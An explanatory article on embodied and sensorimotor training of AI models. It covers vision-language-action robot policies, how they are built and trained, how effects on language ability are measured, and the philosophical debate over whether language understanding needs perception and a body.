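# Embodied and sensorimotor training of AI agents, and what it does to their language ability and values

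## What embodied and sensorimotor training means, and how transfer is measured

Embodied training teaches an AI model to act in a physical or simulated world, where its actions change what it observes next. The term also covers learning from recordings of such actions. Sensorimotor training is the narrower case where the inputs are sensory signals, such as camera images, and the outputs are low-level movements or key presses. Robotics laboratories and game researchers do both, and many now start from a model already trained on language.

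That starting point raises the question of how the training affects the model's language ability. Learning to move an arm may reduce a model's ability to write, calculate or answer questions, and developers may be unable to prevent the loss. Acting might instead improve reasoning in text. Other researchers ask whether sight and movement alter what a model knows about words, or how it behaves and what it values. The answers may differ, since a model could get worse at mathematics while its knowledge of words stays the same.

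### From predicting text to moving a cup

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a text. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a language model first trained on about 6 trillion tokens, of which 76.1 percent came from web pages and 13.6 percent from academic documents. That much text includes many sentences about objects such as cups and shelves, but no pictures of them.

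Many recent models are trained on more than text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists text, code, images, audio and video among the pretraining data, followed by training on instructions, rewards and human preferences. People still call such systems language models, so when someone compares an embodied model with the "language model" it came from, the original may already have been trained on many images.

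A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Given an image from a robot arm's camera and the instruction "put the cup on the shelf", it can report that the cup is to the left of the plate, but it cannot move the cup. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes the same image and instruction and produces robot or game actions. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) introduced that name for VLMs trained further on robot recordings, with each movement written as tokens, like a short sentence. The pretrained model inside a VLA is called its backbone.

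Training gives the robot a policy, which is a mapping from what it observes to what it does. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) defines the inputs as an image, an instruction and, optionally, the state of the robot's joints. In the cup example, the policy turns the current camera frame and the instruction into the next small movement, then repeats this with a new frame. Nearly all such policies output a target position some 5 to 50 times a second, as Zhang and Deng (2026) explain in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, and separate hand-tuned controllers work out the force.

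There are two main ways to train a policy. In behaviour cloning, a person steers the arm through the task many times and the policy learns to copy the recordings. *RL²-VLA* (2026) gives the objective, which in simplified form is

maximise the average of log π(a | o, ℓ),

where π is the policy, a the recorded action, o the observation and ℓ the instruction. If the person moved the gripper left at some moment and the policy gave that move a probability of 0.2, training pushes the figure up. Nobody has to say whether the cup reached the shelf.

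In reinforcement learning (RL) the policy acts for itself and receives rewards for the results. The objective becomes

maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward at the first step and γ, a number usually just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the cup robot earns a single reward of 1 when the cup stands on the shelf, and γ is 0.99. Success at step 50 is then worth 0.61 and success at step 100 is worth 0.37, so training favours the quicker route.

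Behaviour cloning, in which a model learns to copy demonstrated actions, dominates in robotics, according to both *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) and *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). Most evidence about how robot training affects language therefore comes from models trained this way.

### Perception, copied action and interaction

Writers use "embodiment" for at least three kinds of training. In passive perception, the model learns from images or video, such as footage of cups on a shelf, and nothing it does affects what it receives. In copied action, it learns to reproduce movements from recordings that pair them with images. In interaction, it acts and learns from the results, for example by moving a cup and then receiving images showing that the cup has tipped over.

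Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, keep perception and embodiment apart, and define the latter as "situated action taking". They ask whether a paper plate or a ceramic one would make the better frisbee. A model with endless hours of video would probably fail, they argue, because it has never thrown a plate to find out. The example is shaky, since somebody may have written the answer down, but the distinction survives it: an agent that acts can run a test that no recording happens to contain. (Behind the argument lies the older problem of symbol grounding, or how words come to be connected to the things they refer to.)

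One system can go through more than one of these arrangements. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games from the screen image with keyboard and mouse. The paper defines embodiment as acting to change an environment and learning from the consequences. But most of the agent's gameplay data were recordings of human players, which it learned to copy. It was trained with rewards for its own play afterwards.

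| System | Receives sensory input | Copies recorded actions | Learns from results of its own actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model | Yes | No | No |
| Robot trained on demonstrations | Yes | Yes | No |
| Game agent trained on rewards | Yes | Sometimes, as a first stage | Yes |
| Text adventure agent trained on rewards | No | Sometimes, as a first stage | Yes |

Text adventure agents are a borderline case. In *Zork*, a 1970s game that researchers still use as a benchmark, the player types "climb large tree" and the program replies that a bird's nest with a jewelled egg is within reach. The player's actions change what they observe next, but there is nothing to see and no limb to move. Jansen (2021), in *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments*, counts such games as embodied. Under the definition at the head of this section, they are embodied training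 but not sensorimotor training. A software agent that types commands and reads the output would qualify as embodied training on much the same grounds. Text games are useful because they involve interaction without perception, so if an agent gained as much from *Zork* as from training with a camera and an arm, the camera and arm could not be the cause of the gain.

These categories are easy to confuse. In *Language Models Meet World Models* (2023), Xiang, Tao and colleagues sent agents around a simulated household, some doing chores planned by a search program and others wandering at random. They then trained a language model on written accounts of what happened. The researchers call this embodied experience, but it is copied action in written form, because the language model neither saw the house nor chose any action in it during training.

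The other is *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a VLM on the arcade game Snake. A separate game-playing network had generated the 36,000 training positions, and the VLM was rewarded for correctly naming the best and worst moves in each. Its answers did not affect which position it saw next. It was therefore trained on rewards without learning from the effects of its own actions in the game, although the two usually go together.

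### Two directions of transfer

Transfer occurs when training on one kind of task changes performance on another. Between language and action it can run either way.

Language knowledge can help a robot act. RT-2 was trained on web data and on recordings from 13 robots that worked in an office kitchen over 17 months. It could place an object beside a particular number or icon, although no robot recording contained such a command, because it had learned about numbers and icons from the web data. But Brohan and colleagues say that its physical skills stayed within the range of the robot data.

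Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *VLM4VLA*. They turned several VLMs into robot policies, and also trained identical networks on the same robot data from random starting weights. On simulated tasks such as picking up a carrot and stacking cubes, a policy built on the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B succeeded 48 percent of the time with pretraining and 15.75 percent without it. It is less clear how much of this benefit came from language, because a random start removes visual and verbal learning together, and the researchers identified the vision component as the main bottleneck in further tests. VLMs with stronger general abilities did not reliably make better robot policies. The correlation between general ability and robot performance was 0.84 on one simulated benchmark, and −0.36 and −0.19 on two others.

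Researchers had paid much less attention to the opposite direction, how action training changes language ability, when Amin and Rayz (2024) reviewed the field in *Embodied Language Learning*. Most had wanted a robot that carried out instructions, and measured how well it did so. Amin and Rayz point out that nobody had assessed the full range of language ability even in a version of RT-2 trained to reason in words before acting. They propose that an embodied model should keep the language ability of its disembodied predecessor and improve on it. Whether it does either is the central question about embodied training of language models.

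### Points, percentages and retention

Retention is how much of its earlier language ability a model keeps after embodied training. Positive transfer is an improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. Researchers report both as changes in a test score, and they do so in two ways that are easy to confuse. The difference in points is one. The other is the relative change:

relative change = (score after − score before) ÷ score before.

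If a model scores 50 on a language test before it learns to move cups and 40 afterwards, it has lost 10 points, a relative change of −20 percent. A rise from 50 to 55 would be a gain of 5 points, or 10 percent. A fall from 10 to 5 is also a change of 5 points, but the relative change is −50 percent. A drop from 50 to nearly nothing is usually called catastrophic forgetting, a sharp loss of earlier abilities caused by training on new data.

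Guessing complicates this, because a model that knows nothing scores about 25 out of 100 on a test with four options per question. A fall from 50 to 40 therefore removes 10 of the 25 points above chance, so the loss of ability is closer to 40 percent than to 20 percent.

Relative figures also omit the starting level. SIMA Team report that their agent's score on a test of competition mathematics fell by 25.5 percent after the copying stage. That could be a fall from 80 to about 60 or from 40 to about 30. The average improvement of 64.28 percent that Xiang and colleagues report across 18 tasks is also relative.

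The choice of test matters as much as how the change is calculated. Xiang and colleagues checked retention by measuring perplexity on a sample of general text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, so lower is better. It rose 2.7 percent, from 3.443 to 3.537, which means the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. But this result doesn't show whether the model could still solve an equation.

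### What it takes to credit embodiment

Suppose the cup robot's backbone scores 50 on a text reasoning test before robot training and 55 after. A researcher would need to make four comparisons before concluding that embodiment improved its reasoning. The same four apply if the score falls.

Comparing a model's scores before and after embodied training can show that they changed, but not what caused the change. Any further training can shift a model's scores, for instance by changing the length or format of its answers. SIMA Team made only this comparison for their language and reasoning tests.

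The next control is a model given equal training on non-embodied data. It has the same starting model, training method and number of examples, but ordinary text or image questions replace the robot data. If it reaches 54, one point of the five-point gain can be attributed to embodiment. Researchers often approximate this control with a model that another team trained. Xie and colleagues compared their game-trained model with one trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the two averaged 50.6 and 50.1 on mathematics tests that include images. The two models differ in much besides their training data, so this does not count as equal training. Their other control was tighter. They kept the Snake positions and the training method but replaced the correct moves with random ones, and the average score stayed within about a point of the untrained model's. Reinforcement learning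 on Snake positions was therefore not enough by itself to produce the gain, though equal training on another kind of puzzle might have been.

A third check presents the same task as text. The cup robot's model, for example, would receive a written description of the scene instead of an image and produce a typed command instead of a movement. Some environments already support this. ALFWorld, which Jansen describes, renders the same household in both 3D and text. In the Snake study, the untrained model averaged 49.1 across three groups of visual reasoning tests. Training on the game as text alone raised the average to 59.6, and adding images of the board raised it to 62.3, so about four-fifths of the gain was achieved without images.

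The hardest comparison to arrange is between a learner that acts and one that passively receives exactly the same experience. The psychologists Held and Hein did this in 1963 by linking two kittens so that both had the same visual input but only one controlled the movement. Only the kitten in control developed adequate vision. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) describes a similar experiment with neural networks. Two identical networks learned Atari video games from the same batches of data in the same order, but only one generated the data by playing. The passive network mostly failed to learn to play well. In a harsher variant, the researchers copied a trained network, froze the original, and continued training the copy on the original's games. The copy started near top performance but quickly got worse in all but the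 easiest games.

This is strong evidence that control over one's own data can matter for learning to act, but it isn't direct evidence about language, since the networks had none. The passive network also received the recorded actions and rewards, so it had more to learn from than an observer would. An equivalent experiment for the cup robot would train a second copy of the backbone on the first robot's complete record, including every dropped cup, and then give it the same reasoning test. If both copies score 55, the gain came from the content of the experience rather than from controlling the arm.

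## The argument that language understanding needs a body

The main theoretical reason to expect embodied training to improve a language model is an argument that a system with nothing but words cannot understand them. It is older than chatbots, and in its usual form it has four steps:

1. Words get their meaning from a connection to things outside language, as "cup" does from cups.
2. Text contains only relations among words.
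3. A model trained on text alone therefore lacks meaning.
4. Perception and action would supply it.

Researchers disagree about nearly all of this argument. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of people who work on language processing, in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### The dictionary and the octopus

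Harnad (1990), the psychologist who named the difficulty, asks the reader in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every unfamiliar word leads to more unfamiliar words. This would be very hard for someone who already speaks another language, though codebreakers have done similar things by drawing on a first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no language at all. He adds in a note that access to the whole of Chinese literature wouldn't help.

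In his solution, a system first learns to recognise horses from the images they cast on its sensors, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys. It learns "stripes" in the same way. It can then learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes", and could recognise the first zebra it saw.

Only some words need this direct link. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, a 2008 study, treats a dictionary as a network and looks for a set of words that would let a learner learn all the others from definitions alone. Harnad put the smallest such set at around 1,000 words in *Vector Grounding?*, a 2023 post on his blog Skywritings.

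Harnad's 1990 paper is mostly about sight. He sets motor skills aside in a note, though he says they are no doubt as important. He was also writing about programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and he thought neural networks might provide the link between names and images.

Thirty years later, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to neural networks that learn from text. A language model receives only the form of language, which they define as its observable side, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate by it.

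In one thought experiment, two English speakers on neighbouring islands exchange typed messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable and learns to predict one islander's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in that person's place. It handles small talk well, but when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has built and asks for suggestions, it can only repeat a phrase it has seen before, such as "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it can't give her a useful answer.

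The story makes two claims: the octopus means nothing by its words, and its answers will eventually reveal this. Newer language models have weakened the second claim. Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) pointed out that language models by then often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. It therefore changed the story so that the islanders might never notice the switch. Many people will still feel that the octopus doesn't mean anything by "coconut", but that intuition no longer depends on the octopus making a mistake.

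Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds by hearing a person in the room but not by hearing television or radio. This is evidence against learning language from words alone. But television also has pictures, so the evidence supports a need for other people at least as much as a need for perception.

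### What people leave out of text

Bisk and colleagues arrange the possible sources of language learning into five "World Scopes": a small curated collection of text, the internet, perception, embodiment and social interaction. Each of the last three is supposed to provide something that the scopes before it cannot.

"Experience Grounds Language" illustrates the difference between learning from text, video and physical interaction with the question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A model trained on internet text may know that oranges and baseballs both roll. A model that has also watched video may see which of the objects deform, but will probably misjudge how much force that takes, because people treat baseballs much more roughly than oranges. An agent that has handled all three could tell that the orange and the baseball have similar weight and texture, and that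 the orange and the banana both have peel and can be eaten.

All of that fits into a few sentences, so the example doesn't show that text cannot convey the information. Bisk and colleagues argue more convincingly that writers leave out the obvious because they assume readers have seen and heard the same things they have. The text a model learns from is therefore missing that information.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who announced in late 2025 that he was leaving Meta, is the best-known current critic of learning from text. His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, aims to build world models, which he describes as systems that understand physics and have persistent memory (Smith, 2025). In remarks that Brown University (2026) published on 1 April, LeCun dismissed the expectation that large language models will reach human-level intelligence as "complete BS". He wants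 models that learn from video, audio and other noisy data and predict what the world will be like after an action, so that a machine can use the predictions to plan.

He also argues from the quantity of data, as reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. All the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read. A four-year-old has taken in about as much through vision alone, or about 1.7 megabytes a second if the child has been awake for 16,000 hours.

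Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, since one moment of vision looks much like the next. Children blind from birth receive far less data and still learn to talk and reason. LeCun's claim also differs from Harnad's because it is a forecast about what language models will be able to do. A model trained on enough video might satisfy much of it without a body.

### Whether meaning depends on reference

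In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the argument's premise that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. They ask the reader to imagine postage stamps that are made of clear glass, too small to see, or larger than a house. These would still be stamps because of how they relate to letters, payment and delivery. On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mostly in its relations to other concepts, so a model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to get them delivered already has part of the meaning of "stamp".

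Abstract words strengthen the case that understanding language doesn't require a body, since people understand "prime number" without ever having seen one. Those who hold this view also cite evidence that neural networks arrange words in ways that resemble human judgements of which words are similar, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains.

The same set of relations between concepts can fit more than one world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that indefinitely many networks of concepts are internally consistent, and that something outside the network has to determine which one fits our world. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" in everything ever written. A learner with only that text would find it consistent, but would turn left when told to turn right.

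Piantadosi and Hill hold that a learner with the right relations can work out what a word refers to. That seems plausible for "stamp", since few other things are stuck to letters and paid for in advance. It is less plausible for words whose relations are symmetrical, like "left" and "right", and it may fail for some sensory words.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that relations between words may be enough for meaning only for logical words such as "and" and "not", which don't refer to anything. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that conceptual role theory applies most naturally to these words, but maintains that even an "and" produced by a language model is meaningless.

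### Whether text is cut off from the world

People wrote the text that models learn from, often because of something they had seen or done. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because they learned the word from others whose use of it traces back to the real thing. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model's words refer to things in the same way, through the people whose text it learned from.

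"The Vector Grounding Problem" distinguishes five things that researchers call grounding. A word might be connected to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, to a store of facts, to sensory and motor representations inside the system, or to the thing it refers to. The paper argues that only the last, referential grounding, makes a word about something in the world. If a system connects the word "cup" to an internal image of a cup, we still have to explain what makes the image about cups.

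Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, called a sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and every movement they make. Engineers fit it to millions of people at birth and train a network to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would connect words to sights, sounds and movements in great detail, but it would still be learning from records of people's contact with the world, as a language model does. They conclude that perception and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, though they accept that such recordings would contain far more information about the world than text.

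A robot policy trained by behaviour cloning is a small version of this network. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, behaviour cloning could add a lot of information to a language model without giving it a new kind of connection to the world.

On their positive account, a representation must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire, and the system must have acquired the function of getting that thing right, so that it can also get it wrong. They argue that chatbots acquire such a function when they are trained on human ratings. Raters reward truthful answers, so the model's success depends on the facts.

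This step is the weakest because raters can only reward what they believe to be true, or what sounds true, so the function the model acquires may be to satisfy the rater. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that reference is the kind of grounding that matters, but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

Bender and Koller concede that some text contains more than form. Code on the web often comes with tests that pair an input with the correct output, and they accept that a learner could in principle get the meaning of a programming language from these pairs. They add that its developers would first have to equip it to identify and interpret the tests. But a model that predicts the next token in a test file has to predict the output too, whether or not anyone has told it what a test is. The web contains many similar pairs, such as exam questions with answers, so the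 line between form and meaning is hard to draw in real training data.

Harnad accepts that people can learn a great deal through other people's words, but denies that they can learn everything this way. Skywritings distinguishes direct grounding, the ability to recognise and handle the thing a word refers to, from indirect grounding through language. Most words need only indirect grounding, but the learner must have about 1,000 directly grounded words of its own, or the definitions will be circular. By this standard, no chatbot understands language, however much text it was trained on, but a robot that could learn to recognise and manipulate things at a human level might.

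The disagreement is partly about what "grounding" should cover. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's words refer to things in the world, such as uranium, while Harnad asks whether the words mean anything to the model.

### Whether thought requires senses

The philosopher David Chalmers disputes a different part of the argument. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) reduces it to two premises, that language models lack senses and that genuine thought requires them. He challenges the second by describing a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created floating in space, unable to see or feel even his own limbs. Avicenna held that the man would still affirm his own existence.

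Chalmers starts with arithmetic. It seems conceivable that a system without senses could judge that one plus one is two, and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. If nothing rules this out, thought does not always require senses. The theory that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience might rule it out, but Chalmers finds that theory plausible for "red" and much less plausible for "two".

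He then considers a pure thinker that can also exchange text. It would learn about Barack Obama much as most people do, from what others have written, and could refer to him in the same way. But it would not fully grasp sensory concepts such as red, or concepts of bodily action such as dancing.

The argument shows at most that thought without senses is possible. Chalmers doesn't claim that language models think, and he accepts that a human born without any senses would very probably never develop the ability to think. A defender of grounding could therefore make the weaker claim that even if a mind without senses could exist, no realistic training process would produce one from text.

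### Colour words and people blind from birth

People blind from birth have never seen red, but they can use the word competently and know a great deal about which things are which colour. They learned this largely from what sighted people told them. The strictest version of the grounding argument, which holds that every word needs its own link to the senses, is therefore false.

An anonymous correspondent raised an objection with Harnad, suggesting that language models learn about the world from descriptions, as blind people learn about colour. Harnad replied that blind people understand the descriptions because they have grounded enough other words in their own experience. Someone who has touched a strawberry and felt the heat of a fire can connect the word "red" to those experiences, even without knowing what red looks like. Helen Keller is a common example, but she could touch, taste and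 smell, and as Chalmers notes, she was not born deaf or blind.

A text-only model lacks all the senses, and no known human case matches that. Blind people show that language can fill in for one missing sense when a learner has others, but not whether it could fill in for all of them. Blind children also grow up among people who talk and respond to them, which Bender and Koller consider essential, so it is unclear how much of their success comes from their remaining senses and how much from this interaction.

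Chalmers would say that a person who has never seen colour only partly understands "red", although they may answer most questions about it correctly. If so, someone can lack part of a word's meaning without a test revealing it.

### Three predictions

No benchmark score could settle whether an octopus that never makes a mistake means what it types. Harnad accepted something close to this in 1990, when he wrote in a note that if symbols alone produced all the performance AI engineers wanted, there would be no reason to demand that the symbols have meaning of their own. But he also suspected that grounding might improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. Experiments can check at least three consequences of the argument.

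One prediction of the argument is that text-only models should lack sensory and motor knowledge, such as how things look and feel and which parts of the body people use with them. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's answers with human ratings of the same words. Early evidence on colour and space went against the prediction. In experiments by Patel and Pavlick, described by Coelho Mollo and Millière, GPT-3 was given a few colour names paired with the numerical codes that computers use for colours, and then produced good codes for names it had not been shown. It also learned directions in a small grid made of text characters, even when the experimenters rotated the grid. Smaller models failed to generalise in this way. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how colours and directions are arranged relative to one another, and needed only a few examples to orient that arrangement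 correctly.

The argument also implies that adding perception should supply any missing sensory knowledge. Bisk and colleagues expected the gains to show up on existing language benchmarks, most clearly in unfamiliar cases, such as whether a particular car will fit through a particular tunnel. Chalmers expects two powerful models to perform almost equally well on text tasks if they have the same information, one as images and the other as written descriptions. He points out that the text-only and image-trained versions of GPT-4 scored very similarly on law exams and other standardised tests. The image-trained version gained little even though it had extra information, which supports his view for general text tasks. But law exam questions rarely depend on how things look or feel, so they are a poor test of sensory knowledge.

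Finally, adding action should supply more than perception alone does. This claim matters most for embodied training but has the least argument behind it. Harnad discusses movement only in a note, and LeCun's proposal relies heavily on video. Bisk and colleagues argue for the claim directly, using the examples of the frisbee and the orange. Testing it properly would take an experiment like Held and Hein's kitten study.

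A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because current robots may not provide the right kind of action. The agent in the orange and baseball example handles things and learns mostly how heavy they are and how hard to grip them. In a robot, separate controllers usually manage the force, so a language model inside it could pick up thousands of oranges without learning much about their weight.

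## How robot models are built from language models

What a language model can learn from a robot depends on how developers connect the two. A pretrained vision-language model (VLM) outputs only text, so to turn it into a vision-language-action model (VLA), developers must choose how it will output movements and find recordings to train it on. They represent movements as tokens or as continuous numbers, and many recent models use both during training.

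### Movements as tokens

RT-2 wrote each number in a movement as a token. Suppose a gripper can move between −0.1 and 0.1 metres along one axis in a single step. The developers cut that range into 256 equal bins, numbered from 0, each about 0.8 millimetres wide. For a move of 0.02 metres the calculation is

(0.02 + 0.1) ÷ 0.2 × 256 = 153.6,

which falls in bin 153, so the token for 153 becomes the training target. When the trained model outputs that token, software converts it back to the middle of the bin, 0.0199 metres, an error of less than a tenth of a millimetre. RT-2 needed eight such numbers for each action: three for position, three for rotation, one for the gripper and one to end the task.

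The model can learn these tokens without any change to its architecture, using the same loss it already used for text, −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct token. If p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69.

But the loss penalises bin 152 as much as bin 3, although choosing 152 would put the gripper less than a millimetre off. The model also generates tokens one at a time, and a two-armed robot that needs 14 numbers per step and 50 steps a second would need 700 tokens a second. Some developers therefore use a tokeniser called FAST, which compresses a stretch of movement into fewer tokens.

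A bin number also has little to do with what the model learned from text. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with an ordinary phrase such as "move forward 5 cm". Software writes the phrases from the recorded positions, using a fixed template of verb, direction, distance and unit, so nobody has to label anything by hand. Each phrase gives the net movement over a short stretch of the recording.

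Generating words is slow, however. Zha and colleagues report that earlier models that acted by writing out words or digits ran between 0.2 and 4 times a second. Their own model uses the phrases only to train its backbone. A separate component, which runs 25 times a second, produces the movements. It learns by flow matching, now a common way to generate robot actions.

### Movements from noise

Flow matching produces an action by starting from random noise and shifting it, in a few steps, towards something a demonstrator might have done. During training, the developer takes a recorded action A, draws random noise e and picks a number t between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture

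tA + (1 − t)e,

along with t, the camera image and the instruction. It learns to predict A − e, which is the direction and distance from the noise to the action. The loss is the squared difference between its prediction and A − e.

Developers usually rescale movements first, so that the range from −0.1 to 0.1 metres becomes −1 to 1 and a move of 0.02 metres becomes 0.2. If the noise is −0.6 and t is 0.25, the network receives 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × (−0.6) = −0.4. The correct prediction is 0.2 − (−0.6) = 0.8. A prediction of 0.7 would give a loss of (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. Unlike the token loss, this loss penalizes a wrong number less when it is closer to the correct one.

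When the robot is working, there is no recorded action to aim for, so the network starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions. If the noise is −0.6 and the network correctly predicts 0.8 at each of four equal steps, each step adds a quarter of 0.8, or 0.2. The value goes from −0.6 to −0.4, −0.2, 0 and finally 0.2, which software converts back to 0.02 metres.

The noise is useful when several actions would be equally good. Suppose half the demonstrators carried the cup to the left of a plate and half to the right. A network trained to output one action with the smallest squared error would learn the average and carry the cup into the plate. In flow matching, some starting noise leads to the left route and some to the right. The path from noise to action is then no longer straight, because early on the noisy input could have come from either route.

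Flow matching also produces many numbers together. *Qwen-VLA* (2026), a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model that generates 16 time steps of arm movement at once. (Its formula runs the other way, with pure noise at 1 and the action at 0, so its target is e − A.)

### Joining the two networks

The network that does the flow matching is usually called the action expert. It takes the backbone's internal representation of the image and instruction as input and is much smaller than the backbone. Qwen-VLA joins a 1.15-billion-parameter action expert to a 4-billion-parameter VLM. π0.7, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, pairs an 860-million-parameter expert with Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

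Some VLAs also generate text before they act. Physical Intelligence's earlier π0.5 turns a general command, such as tidying a spice rack, into a written subtask, such as "pick up the spice bottle". It then uses the subtask as the instruction for its next movements.

Developers often train the two networks together on a weighted sum of losses:

total loss = w₁ × flow-matching loss on actions + w₂ × next-token loss on text.

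In Qwen-VLA's fine-tuning stage, w₁ is 1.0 and w₂ is 0.1. The text part comes from captions and questions about images, and the Qwen team includes it mainly to preserve the backbone's existing knowledge.

Developers must also decide whether the action expert's errors should change the backbone. The expert starts with random weights, so its early errors could disturb a backbone that already works well. Zha and colleagues block these errors from reaching the backbone, a technique called knowledge insulation, and train the backbone only on text such as their movement phrases. The Qwen team lets the errors change the backbone, but only after the expert has had some training. The choice also affects how much language ability the backbone keeps.

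Qwen-VLA's training has four stages:

1. The team freezes the VLM and trains only the action expert, which has to produce whole movements from a written instruction and a description of the robot, without any images.
2. It unfreezes both networks and trains them on a large mixture of robot, human, navigation and image-text data.
3. It fine-tunes them on selected demonstrations.
4. It applies reinforcement learning in one simulator, with a reward of 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise.

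The first stage, which teaches the robot to move without images, raised success on a simulated benchmark from 60.9 to 71.1 percent. Including images at this point lowered the score. *Qwen-VLA*'s explanation is that an expert trained with images can rely on visual cues, whereas one trained without them has to learn which instructions go with which movements. The result depended heavily on the data. The best mixture was about 80 percent real robot recordings, with the images removed, and 20 percent computer-generated movements. Real recordings alone gave 51.0 percent, which was worse than the 60.9 percent achieved by skipping the stage.

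The reinforcement learning stage added much less. It raised the success rate from 70.8 to 73.7 percent in the simulator used for that training, and changed it by less than one point on every other benchmark. Nearly all of Qwen-VLA's skill therefore comes from copying recorded movements.

The Qwen team also tested whether the model performs better when given the robot's joint angles. They raised success by at most 0.7 points on the easier version of a two-armed benchmark, from 88.7 percent, and 1.3 points on the harder version, from 87.4 percent. The team left them out of the standard model, which makes sense as engineering because the cameras usually show where the arm is. But the main inputs to the backbone are therefore still images and text, as they were before it controlled a robot. If a body can supply a new kind of meaning, this design is unlikely to provide much of it.

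### What developers train on in late 2026

Physical Intelligence considers its training recipe more important than its architecture, according to The Decoder. Developers now differ widely in what they train on.

| System | Developer | Main training material or method |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 | Physical Intelligence | Robot demonstrations, labelled for quality, speed and subtask |
| Qwen-VLA | Alibaba | Robot demonstrations, about three-quarters of the mixture |
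| GR00T 2 | NVIDIA | First-person human video, about 92 percent of the hours |
| DYNA-2 | Dyna Robotics | First-person human video, over 1 million hours |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | Xiaomi | 100,000 hours from hand-held recording devices |
| WALL-OSS-1.0 | X Square Robot | Joint training on language and action |
| GO-3 | AGIBOT | Prediction of future observations before acting |

Robot demonstrations are the most direct training data because they contain the movements a robot has to make. But they are slow to collect, since a person usually has to steer the robot by remote control. Qwen-VLA's training mixture includes over 10,000 hours of public robot recordings and over 1,000 hours of the team's own. Manipulation recordings, some of them simulated, make up 74.2 percent of the mixture, and image-text data makes up 8.5 percent. The rest is navigation, human movement and other simulated data.

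Physical Intelligence gets more out of its recordings by labelling them in more detail. A typical training example used to pair a movement with a short command such as "fold the t-shirt". For π0.7, the company adds written subtasks, notes on the speed and quality of the demonstration, and sometimes an image of what the next intermediate result should look like. Because the labels distinguish slow or failed attempts from good ones, the company can use those attempts for training too. Since October 2026, it has also let outside developers adapt its latest models to their own robots (Physical Intelligence, *Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026).

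*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA on 10 November, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. The previous version, which *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presented in July, extended control from the hands to the whole body.

Video of people is far more plentiful than robot recordings, but it does not come with a record of their movements. Developers reconstruct these movements with hand-tracking software. The Qwen team, for example, describes each hand by the position and rotation of the wrist and ten numbers for the pose of the fingers, which makes 32 numbers per step for two hands. A model can then learn to copy the movements much as it would copy a robot demonstration.

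The training data for NVIDIA's GR00T models has quickly shifted toward human video. NVIDIA trained GR00T N1.6 on a few thousand hours of recordings from remote-controlled robots, and reports using 20,854 hours of first-person human video for its successor, N1.7. GR00T 2, presented in November 2026, used 402,730 hours of human video, 10,184 hours from hand-held grippers and 23,500 hours from remote-controlled robots, according to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026). With a hand-held gripper, a person does the task, but the recorded movement is already that of a gripper.

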